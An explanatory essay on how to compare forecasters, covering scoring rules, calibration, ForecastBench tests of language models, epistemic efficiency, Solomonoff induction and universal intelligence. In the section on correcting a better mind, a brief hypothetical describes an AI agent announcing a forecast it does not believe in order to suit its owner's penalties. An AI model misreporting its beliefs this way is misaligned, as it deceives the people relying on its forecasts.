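Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy's later claim that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". This looks too strong by the Brier score, since Clara loses 0.017 and still does much better than Anna. But it is right by the logarithmic score. Even if Clara had been slightly more cautious and said 99.9% and 0.1%, her logarithmic score would be 0.83, worse than that of Anna, who never looks at the sky.

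In a series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of those that gave it a probability of 80% or more. He wrote that a forecaster who uses "only zeros and unities" (probabilities of 0% or 100%) without the skill to justify them fools only himself. He also reported that some of the early criticism of his score came from people disillusioned to learn how seldom anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

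An omniscient forecaster would say 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, and would get a perfect score of 0 under either rule. Certain knowledge and predictive accuracy therefore don't need separate scales, because omniscience is the best possible result on the scale that ranks Anna, Ben and Clara. Clara also says only 0% or 100%, but she doesn't get a perfect score because she is sometimes wrong.

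Raising a credence from 0.99 to 1 would take infinitely strong evidence, but the two are close in accuracy. A forecaster who gives 99% to everything that happens has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a logarithmic score of about 0.01. A perfect score is 0 on both, so certainty would barely improve her accuracy.

### What makes a comparison fair?

Forecasters should answer the same questions. In a desert town where rain falls on 5 days in 100, someone who says 5% every morning scores 0.0475. This is less than half of Ben's score, but only because rain is so rare there.

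When forecasters answer different questions, their scores need adjusting. ForecastBench, a running test of how well language models forecast world events, adopted such an adjustment in 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that they estimate how hard each question was and penalise errors on hard questions less. This works better the more the questions overlap. The test also includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. At the time, they and OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 had answered no questions in common, so the two were compared only through other models that had answered some of the questions each had answered.

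Forecasters being compared should also make their forecasts on the same date. Someone who forecasts Saturday's weather on Friday has more information than someone who forecasts it on Monday. Other people's forecasts are information too. ForecastBench gave some models the current prediction-market estimate for a question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. The model gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the market was half a percentage point. Its forecasts were good because the market's were, so they reveal little about how well the model could forecast on its own.

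Skill is easier to judge against a baseline. A common measure is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline score).

With Anna as the baseline, Ben has a skill of 51% and Clara 43%. ForecastBench's baseline is a forecaster who always says 50% and so scores 0.25. Against that baseline, Ben's skill rises to 59%, and Anna gets 16% for knowing the climate. A percentage of the possible improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which it may not be with the information available.

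Even the climatic baseline takes some knowledge, because nobody knows in advance exactly how wet a period will be. In Brier's example, a forecaster expects more rain than usual and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, where the climate records suggest 20%. If it rains on three days in ten, she scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and a forecast based on the climate records scores 0.44. She does better even though she cannot tell which days are more likely to have rain.

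Finally, a reliable ranking needs enough questions. Ben's lead over Anna averages 0.107 a day, with a standard error of about 0.026, so luck is unlikely to explain it. His lead over Clara averages 0.017, with a standard error of about 0.010, which falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Reaching that threshold would take about 125 days with the same pattern of results. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the days as independent, and wet days tend to come in runs. For a similar reason, Bastani and colleagues wait for about 50 days of predictions before they rank a new model, even though their test poses 500 questions a round.

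### When proper rules disagree

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Clara beats Anna on the Brier score but does infinitely worse on the logarithmic score. Clara is poorly calibrated, but the choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters.

Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dev, is good at identifying days when rain is impossible. He forecasts a 0% chance of rain on 50 days, all of which are dry, and a 60% chance on the other 50, of which 30 are wet.

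| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.103 | 0.355 |
| Dev | 0.120 | 0.337 |

Whether the farmer thinks Ben or Dev understands the weather better depends on the price of covering his hay. If covering it costs £5, he loses £500 by following Ben and £250 by following Dev. If it costs £50, he loses £2,100 with Ben and £2,500 with Dev. Dev's forecasts suit people for whom being unprepared for rain is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to such cases.

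Foster and Hart construct a similar reversal between the Brier score and another standard proper rule, the spherical score, also with two perfectly calibrated forecasters. They prove that a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated under any bounded proper rule, but which of two forecasters has sorted the cases better can depend on the rule used.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts for users whose aims the forecaster does not know. It measures a user's regret, which is roughly how much worse he does by following the forecasts than by taking the single action that would have been best in hindsight. The paper shows that optimising the Brier score alone cannot guarantee low regret for every possible user, but good calibration can, in the sense that average regret shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate.

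Sometimes, though, all proper rules agree. Suppose a fifth forecaster, Eve, matches Ben on his 70 low-risk days but can divide the 30 days on which he says 80% into two groups. She says 90% on 20 of them, of which 18 are wet, and 60% on the other 10, of which 6 are wet. Anyone who hears Eve's forecasts can reproduce Ben's by saying 80% whenever she says 90% or 60%, but the reverse is impossible because Ben cannot tell the two groups of days apart.

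DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster like Eve "more refined". They define one calibrated forecaster as at least as refined as another if someone could use the first one's forecasts, randomising if necessary, to generate calibrated forecasts with the same pattern as the second's. A more refined forecaster gets a better score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Their results also imply the converse, that a calibrated forecaster who gets a better score under every such rule must be more refined.

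Refinement gives only a partial ordering. Anna is at the bottom, since anyone can imitate her by ignoring what they know. A forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is at the top. Eve ranks above Ben, but neither Ben nor Dev ranks above the other. So a claim that one mind predicts better than another may hold for every purpose, as with Eve and Ben, or only under the chosen score.

### Does accuracy explain the laws of probability?

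So far all the forecasters have obeyed the laws of probability. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, the philosopher James Joyce (1998) tried to show that anyone who cares about accuracy must obey them. He distinguishes two ways for a belief to fit the facts. A full belief is either right or wrong, and a wrong one gets no credit for being close to the truth. A credence, or degree of confidence, is more accurate the higher it is in a truth and the lower it is in a falsehood.

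Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't, although the two should add up to 1. Her average Brier penalty on the two claims is 0.10 if it rains and 0.50 if it stays dry. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it would have been 0.09 or 0.49. She could have worked out in advance that these credences would be more accurate whether or not it rained.

A graph shows why this always happens with the Brier score. Her two credences are the coordinates of a point. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that obey the laws of probability lie on the straight line between them. If her point is off that line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends.

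Joyce proves the same for a whole class of measures. His theorem is that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world. He assumes six things about inaccuracy:

- It changes smoothly as credences change, and grows without limit as they move away from the truth.
- It depends only on the credences and on which claims are true.
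- Moving one credence closer to the truth always reduces it.
- The standard is the same in every possible world.
- If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- Between two equally inaccurate sets, a compromise that leans towards one is exactly as good as a compromise that leans equally far towards the other.

Joyce also argues that the accuracy standard should discourage certainty, because the worst way to be wrong is to be completely confident of a falsehood. He therefore expects a rational person to keep most of her credences about matters of fact between the two extremes, as Ben does and Clara does not.

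The main dispute is over the assumptions about compromises. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the theorem's six assumptions are implausible and that it fails without them. Joyce defends the halfway assumption by saying that if a change of mind doesn't improve accuracy, a bigger change in the same direction shouldn't either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains, this argument supports only the weaker assumption that the halfway set is no worse than the other two.

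The weaker assumption allows the plain-distance penalty, under which Clara beat Ben. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and someone gives each a credence of 1/3. Her total distance from the truth is 4/3. Giving all three a credence of 0 would break the laws of probability, but her total distance would then be only 1, whichever claim was true. Under this penalty, the incoherent credences would therefore count as more accurate.

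Joyce therefore needs an independent reason to reject plain distance. Williams and Pettigrew later tried to provide one, starting from a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a man will hold the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, Ramsey said, the best credence for him is the proportion that are. Plain distance fails this test, because it would favour a credence of 1 if two-thirds of the toadstools were unwholesome. The rules that pass the test and meet two technical conditions are exactly the continuous, additive, strictly proper ones. Ramsey's test is a more natural starting point than Joyce's halfway assumption, and it agrees with the farmer's experience.

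However the dispute ends, forecasts can obey the laws of probability and still be inaccurate. The statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. These beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, but in most climates they will prove badly wrong within a week.

### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

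Calibration is a strange criterion for ranking forecasters, although it looks simpler than a scoring rule because it needs only a forecaster's record and no argument about which rule to use. The statistician Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run.

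Dawid wrote that this result had shaken his confidence in the theory of coherence as a universal guide. Suppose a coherent forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80% of the maximums exceed it. To him, each day was an independent toss of a fair coin. However long the run continues, he has to call it bad luck, because he gave zero probability to being persistently miscalibrated. Real forecasters often are, so giving it zero probability conflicts with Cromwell's rule. If he corrects his forecasts in light of his record, as any sensible person would, he stops being coherent.

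He left open whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. For any fixed forecasting method, we can describe a climate in which its forecasts are miscalibrated. For example, the chance of rain could be 80% whenever the forecaster says 30%, and 20% whenever the forecaster says 80%. Oakes gives a rule that sets the chance of rain for every possible forecast, so that the frequency of rain never matches what the forecaster said.

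That climate works only because the method determines each forecast, which can therefore be known before the weather is chosen. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 1998) treats forecasting as a game against nature and lets the forecaster choose partly at random. He can then bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

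A forecaster can make his stated probabilities roughly match observed frequencies using only his past record and random choices. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when he forecast a 40% chance of rain, and on fewer than 50% of the days when he forecast 50%. Today he picks one of those two forecasts at random. If it rains, a forecast of 50% improves his record and a forecast of 40% worsens it. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With suitable odds of picking each forecast, the expected improvement and damage roughly cancel whether or not it rains.

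A calibration test can also reward someone for ignoring evidence. In an example of Joyce's, a man has strong evidence for two true claims and gives each a credence of 0.9. He gives two false claims 0.5. He then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which. The sensible response is to lower the two credences of 0.5 towards 0. But if he ignored his evidence and gave all four claims 0.5, his calibration error would fall from 0.13 to 0, while his Brier score would rise from 0.13 to 0.25.

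None of these tricks improves resolution. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. If a fair coin toss decided each day's weather instead, no method could get much below 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster can do better only by finding a pattern, such as rain that nearly always lasts exactly two days.

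Foster and Hart also show that calibration can be added to another forecaster's sorting of days. Their method replaces each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she gave the same forecast. Someone who knew no meteorology could do this with Clara's forecasts. Her "100%" would soon become about 80%, her "0%" about 9%, and his score would approach Ben's. If he did the same with Anna's, he would get 30% every day. Zhu and Ebert likewise tell forecasters that statistical correction can always repair reliability, their word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution. To get resolution, a forecaster needs information about how one day differs from another, or the forecasts of someone who has that information.

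Resolution alone would still be a bad test. A forecaster who said 0% before every wet day and 100% before every dry one would have perfect resolution, because he separates the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, even though every forecast is wrong. Anna could get perfect resolution more easily by never repeating a forecast, saying 30.01% one day, 30.02% the next and so on. Every group would then contain a single day, so Murphy's formula would give her perfect resolution and terrible calibration, while her Brier score would still be about 0.21.

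## What would it take to out-predict everyone without knowing everything?

Eve forecasts rain better than Ben because she can tell apart days that look the same to him, but she still never knows whether it will rain. Yudkowsky's idea of epistemic efficiency is about a mind that has this kind of advantage over you on a range of questions, and what you can expect of its mistakes.

### Errors you cannot foresee

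A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star could be far off, but Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that you should not be able to predict that it will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could use any reasoning that led you to expect this, and would already have corrected for it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who expects advanced aliens to guess too low for the Sun because hydrogen atoms are so light that they are easy to overlook, a possibility the aliens can think of too. The idea comes from the efficient market hypothesis in economics, which makes a similar claim about share prices.

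The reasoning can be turned into a short proof. Let X be the true number of atoms. Let a be the agent's estimate, meaning the average of all the values X might have, weighted by the agent's credences. Write I for everything you know, including the estimate once you have heard it, and J for everything the agent knows. If J contains all of I, and you would have reached the agent's credences yourself from the same information, then

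E[X | I] = E[ E[X | J] | I ] = E[a | I] = a.

Here E[X | I] is the average value of X given what you know. The first step takes this average in two stages, and the last step holds because you have heard the estimate. The agent's average error, given everything you know, is therefore zero.

Suppose a star contains either 100 or 200 units of hydrogen, and you think the two are equally likely. The agent has a better telescope. Half the time it estimates 120, and the true figure is then 100 with 80% probability and 200 with 20%. The other half of the time it estimates 180, with those probabilities reversed. The agent is never exactly right. When it estimates 120, it is probably 20 too high but may be 80 too low, and these errors average out to zero. You would probably win a bet that 120 is too high, so saying that you can't predict the direction of the errors is slightly too strong. But you can't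 name a number with a lower expected squared error.

Your best estimate is 150, which has an average squared error of 2,500. The agent's estimate has an average squared error of 1,600. The difference of 900 is the square of 30, the distance between the two estimates. The same relationship holds whenever the agent is efficient relative to you, so an efficient agent is always at least as accurate as you are. It may be no more accurate, though, because someone who has exactly your information and also says 150 is efficient relative to you.

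The proof depends on your having heard the estimate. If an agent tossed a coin to choose between answering 0 and 300, then before hearing its answer you would also expect its error to average zero, but once it said 300, you would know that was too high.

### When you can still correct a better mind

The proof fails if you know something that the agent doesn't. A woman who has just put a coin in one of her two pockets knows which one it is in, but a superintelligence that wasn't watching may have to give each pocket a 50% chance. Arbital also requires that the agent be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. If the truth were sometimes a hypothesis that people could consider and the agent couldn't, people would sometimes predict better.

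It also fails if the agent leaves a bias uncorrected. A commenter on the Arbital page offered a proof that a superintelligence never would. The commenter assumed that a superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about and predicts the remaining errors in its own forecasts better than humans can. If a human could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

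The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion, because someone can be better than you at finding errors in general and still miss one that you notice. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* makes this point about chess. An opponent who is moderately better than you will usually win, but will also make some blunders that you correctly recognize. Doubting your own judgment when a move looks like a blunder makes sense only if the gap in skill is much larger.

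The first assumption can also fail, because an agent may announce a forecast it doesn't believe. If its owner punishes it for every unexpected storm but not for false alarms, it may announce a 30% chance of a storm when it believes the chance is 20%. Anyone who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

Finally, you may be able to make a forecast wrong by acting on it. If an agent tells you which hand you are about to raise, you can raise the other one. This is a small example of the limit Wolpert proved for predictors that are part of the world they predict.

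### Does a superior forecaster have to be efficient?

Yudkowsky argues that corporations are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had seen for years that keeping him was a mistake. Another commenter on the Arbital page objected that efficiency matters little. The commenter argued that being efficient relative to people roughly means being smarter than they are in every way, while people who discuss powerful AI are usually interested in systems that are smarter in some ways. On this view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value changes much when the last human advantage disappears. The commenter called efficiency "a sufficient condition for lots of interesting phenomena" but a necessary condition for almost none, except for how hard it would be for humans to do anything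 useful.

According to a reply on the page, it is very plausible that a mind with enough cognitive power would be efficient. The reply also gives a quick answer to people who predict a powerful AI will believe something for a reason a human can see is bad. It includes the caveat that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

For forecasting, the objection is right. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are always ten percentage points too high, and without that bias she would beat everyone else by 0.05 on the Brier score, where lower is better. The bias adds 0.1², or 0.01, to her score, so she still wins by 0.04. She isn't efficient, because anyone who knows about the bias can improve on her forecasts by subtracting ten points. But they need her forecasts to do this, so she is still the best forecaster working alone.

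### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Efficiency compares a mind with particular people, whereas in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that would do well compared with any method a computer could follow. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains how it works and why he doubts it is as universal as its supporters think.

The method goes as follows.

1. Write the observations as a string of bits, such as 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one.
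2. List every program that could produce such a string, including programs that give only a probability for each bit.
3. Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of about 2^−L, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. After each observation, multiply every program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next bit with the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

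The full list of hypotheses is infinite, but three are enough to show the steps. The first is that every bit is 1, the second is that the bits alternate starting with 1, and the third is that the bits are tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the observations are 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Seen so far | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Forecast that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
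| nothing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 64% |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 6% |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

After the fourth bit, only the coin hypothesis is left, so the predictor assigns a 50% probability to each outcome from then on. With Solomonoff's full list of programs, more than one would always fit the data, so no program's weight would ever reach 1.

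This predictor gave the four bits a combined probability of 1/64. Someone who had believed in the fair coin from the start would have given them 1/16. The ratio is 1/4, which is the coin's starting weight. The average always gives a sequence at least the probability that any one hypothesis gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's starting weight. Under the logarithmic score, the predictor's total penalty therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most −ln(that hypothesis's starting weight), for any sequence of any length.

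This bound holds for people as well as programs. Suppose someone could hear the forecasts of all 8 billion people and gave each person an equal starting weight. Her total penalty would exceed the best forecaster's by at most ln(8 billion), or about 23. Over 10,000 questions, that is about 0.0023 per question on average, and she would beat everyone who trailed the best forecaster by more than that. She would not need to know any of the answers or who the best forecaster was. This method alone can't beat the best forecaster's score, because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. To beat it, she would have to add better hypotheses of her own.

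For a fixed pattern whose shortest program is L bits long, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most L × ln 2. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, it adds at least ln 2 to that loss, so this can happen at most L times. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, it can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the pattern continues for ever.

When the data come from a random process, the predictor should approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that it does. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) state the result in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the expected total of the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones is less than

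K × ln 2 + a constant,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true probabilities. Since the total over infinitely many observations is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero.

The bound limits only the part of the expected Brier penalty that comes from stating the wrong probability, not the part that comes from randomness, so it doesn't imply that the predictor becomes certain of the outcomes. For a fair coin, the ideal predictor's Brier score settles at 0.25.

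The bound also allows very slow learning. If K is 1,000, the total can reach about 693, so the predictor could be off by ten percentage points every day for 69,300 days, or about 190 years of daily weather. The predictor will often learn much faster. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes a case in which the total bound allows a million errors, but a second bound, which accounts for the first observation, shows that only a small fixed number can occur after it.

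Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no general procedure can identify them all. People can approximate the predictor by running many programs for a limited time, but Sterkenburg points out that a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one, so people can't tell when to stop.

Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language makes little difference to the average over a very long sequence. But for any particular sequence, two versions of Solomonoff's predictor can give very different probabilities. Any forecasting method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to some version of the predictor. Sterkenburg concludes that telling researchers to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is barely more useful than telling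 them to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this approach from predicting to acting. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ).

π is the agent and μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

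Many of these environments are random. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin came up heads 80% of the time, the best guess would be two, which would be right 64% of the time. A good player keeps count and changes her guess if the coins seem biased. She gets the highest expected reward without knowing the result of the next toss.

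Legg and Hutter reject an older definition of intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", because a library might count as intelligent under it. They say an agent must also be able to use its knowledge. They don't want to reward lucky guesses either. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Answering "yes" wins the money for twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth he shoots anyone who says "yes". An intelligent player would say "yes" and die, while someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. Their formula averages over possible outcomes, so the dim player gets little credit for surviving.

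AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It weighs all computable environments much as Solomonoff's predictor weighs programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is incomputable.

The formula's ranking of all possible agents depends heavily on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a language that gives very high weight to an environment where an agent that breaks some arbitrary rule of behaviour never gets another reward. With that language, AIXI follows the rule for as long as it expects doing so to bring at least a modest reward. Because it never tries anything else, it never finds out that the danger was imaginary. If agents are then scored with a different language, AIXI can come out close to the minimum, while a suitable choice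 of language can bring any computable agent close to the maximum.

Pure prediction is more robust because a predictor receives the next bit whatever it forecast. A poor choice of starting weights can delay its learning but can't block the evidence.

### Putnam's argument against a best predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every predictor a computer can run will fail on some sequence that a computer can generate. The proof builds such a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, the predictor runs on the bits so far, and the next bit is the one to which it assigns the lower probability, or 0 if it assigns 50% to each.

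Take a rule of Laplace's, under which the forecast for the next bit being 1 is

(number of ones so far + 1) ÷ (number of bits so far + 2).

| Step | Forecast that the bit is 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever, a pattern a child would soon spot. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50%, so its total logarithmic penalty grows by at least 0.69 at every step.

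We can repair the rule by making it predict alternation as long as the bits have alternated from the start, and otherwise work as before. The repaired rule can learn everything the old one could, plus the sequence that defeated it. But the same method now produces 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which defeats the repaired rule. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine", because for every machine, another can learn everything it can and more (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

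Choosing guesses at random doesn't help, because the recipe then writes down the bit the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor still does no better than a coin toss. Foster and Vohra's forecaster could use random choices to stay calibrated on any sequence, but calibration doesn't require predicting the next bit. The recipe fails against Solomonoff's predictor only because that predictor is incomputable, so no program could run it to find out which bit to write.

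Putnam presented his argument as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic for learning from evidence. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel's *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines two things Putnam wanted from such a logic: a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and probabilities that people could use. Such a language has to include arithmetic. The paper shows that if every truth of arithmetic gets a probability of 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. In the most natural weaker system, a formula can define the probabilities, but a computer still can't calculate them. Therefore, no forecaster that runs on a computer, however fast, can be logically omniscient.

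Putnam's argument doesn't show that a forecaster will ever meet the sequence that defeats them. To produce that sequence, something in the world would have to run the forecaster's own method and do the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent in a game might try this, but rain doesn't depend on the forecast.

### Why strong predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proves that no short program can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Simple programs can still learn some very complicated sequences. For example, a program that looks for repetition can learn to predict a million random digits that repeat forever, once it has seen them a couple of times.

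His proof uses Putnam's method. The program that generates the defeating sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that reverse its answers, so it is barely longer than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must need more than n bits, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long. A 500-bit predictor, for example, fails on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 500 bits.

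Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It has to contain one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. The predictor runs all these programs until that many have printed enough bits, then copies one that matches the data so far. It eventually settles on the right sequence, though this could take longer than the age of the universe.

A predictor of more than about 1,000 bits may be powerful without anyone being able to prove it. Legg proves that every consistent system of mathematical axioms has a complexity threshold, and that for any level above it, the system cannot prove that a given program learns every sequence up to that level. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language. He concludes that developing very general predictors must become mainly experimental.

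A predictor needs to be complex only to learn sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short program can eventually learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. By the hundredth bit, that allows more than 10^30 steps, far more than most patterns need. So his theorem doesn't rule out a simple method that learns any pattern people are likely to meet. But this method would be far too slow to use, which is the main reason practical forecasters need a great deal of built-in or learned knowledge.

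### Is the ranking full or partial?

Accuracy ranks minds only partially. Ben and Dev showed that two forecasters can answer the same questions without either being better for every purpose. Rankings can differ even more easily when the questions differ. Belot proves that for some kinds of learning, every method has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first one fails. For example, a method that always predicts the opposite of yours will be right every time yours is wrong.

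Some pairs of predictors can be ranked, as with Laplace's rule and the repaired version, but Putnam's argument shows that the series of improvements never reaches a best one. There is no natural best among agents that also act, either. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving software would be much safer in the car but much worse at almost everything else.

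A full ranking requires someone to choose the questions, their weights and the scoring rule. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. A decathlon likewise produces a winner only because its organisers chose ten events and a points table. But an athlete who beats another in all ten events will win under any sensible table. Similarly, a forecaster who gave more refined forecasts than any human of the weather, the economy and everything else that people ask about would be superior under any proper scoring rule and any positive weights. She would still be superior if she failed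 on some sequence built to defeat her or could not say how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun.

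## Is better prediction enough to make a reasoner more intelligent?

The most accurate forecaster on every subject might still not be the most intelligent reasoner. People also call someone intelligent for explaining things, choosing well, learning quickly, or having original ideas. And some forecasters are accurate only because they have better instruments.

### A dull forecaster with a satellite

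Suppose satellite photographs show an approaching front on 25 mornings out of 100, and it rains on 24 of those days. It also rains on 6 of the other 75. A dull forecaster who has the photographs but hasn't thought much about them says 90% when he sees a front and 15% when he doesn't. His Brier score is 0.069. Ben, who has no photographs but learns all he can from looking at the clouds, gets a worse score of 0.103.

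A forecaster's expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), where r is his forecast and p is the best probability his information allows. The first term measures the error he could have avoided, and the second measures the uncertainty he could not have removed with that information. The dull forecaster's avoidable error averages about 0.005, because he should have said 96% and 8%. The other 0.065 of his penalty is uncertainty left by the photographs. Ben makes no avoidable error, so his whole score of 0.103 comes from having only clouds to look at.

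Nobody knows p for real weather, so we can't usually measure the waste directly. But if two forecasters have the same information, the second term is the same for both, so the difference between their scores is the difference in their waste. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI forecasters along these lines, with 1,417 questions about past events and a fixed library of 15 million documents for research. They report that it can detect Brier score differences of 0.004, which would be enough to catch the dull forecaster. A fair test should also limit the time and computing power each forecaster can use.

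A fair comparison should still let people choose what to look at, as long as they have the same opportunities to observe. In Liptay and colleagues' test, each AI does its own searching, so it can do better by looking in the right place. Another page from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, points out that good predictions take planning. A physicist may have to design an experiment to find out how something behaves, and may realise halfway through building the apparatus that she needs stronger magnets. If Ben and a rival can each order one photograph a morning, and only the rival thinks to order one of the sea that the fronts come from, she deserves credit for her better forecasts. The dull forecaster doesn't deserve credit for his, because his employer handed him the photographs.

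### Prediction without explanation

In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) argues that even perfect prediction is no substitute for understanding. He imagines an extraterrestrial scientist giving us an "oracle" that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship and a test flight to the oracle and learn how the flight would go, but the oracle could not design the ship. If it predicted an explosion on take-off, the engineers would have to find the cause themselves, which would require understanding how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. He adds that we already have one such oracle, the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

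The engineers might still try to get a design from the oracle. They couldn't ask about every possible ship. Even if a ship involved only 100 yes-or-no choices, there would be about 10^30 designs, and checking them at a billion questions a second would take some 40 trillion years. A better approach is to describe an experiment in which a thousand engineers work on the problem for fifty years, and ask the oracle to predict their final drawings. Deutsch doesn't discuss this approach, but he does say that someone has to describe each experiment accurately enough for the oracle to give a useful answer. Describing a thousand engineers that accurately would be much harder than hiring them.

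Deutsch admits that in weather forecasting we might be almost as satisfied with an oracle as with an explanatory theory, if the oracle's forecasts were complete and perfect. Since real forecasts are neither, he wants to know the reasons behind them. He would take more precautions against tomorrow's wind if the forecast came from a distant hurricane than if it came from a nearby area of high pressure. This example is less convincing than the spaceship, because a fuller forecast would be just as useful as the explanation. A householder told of a 5% chance of hurricane winds can take precautions without knowing the cause.

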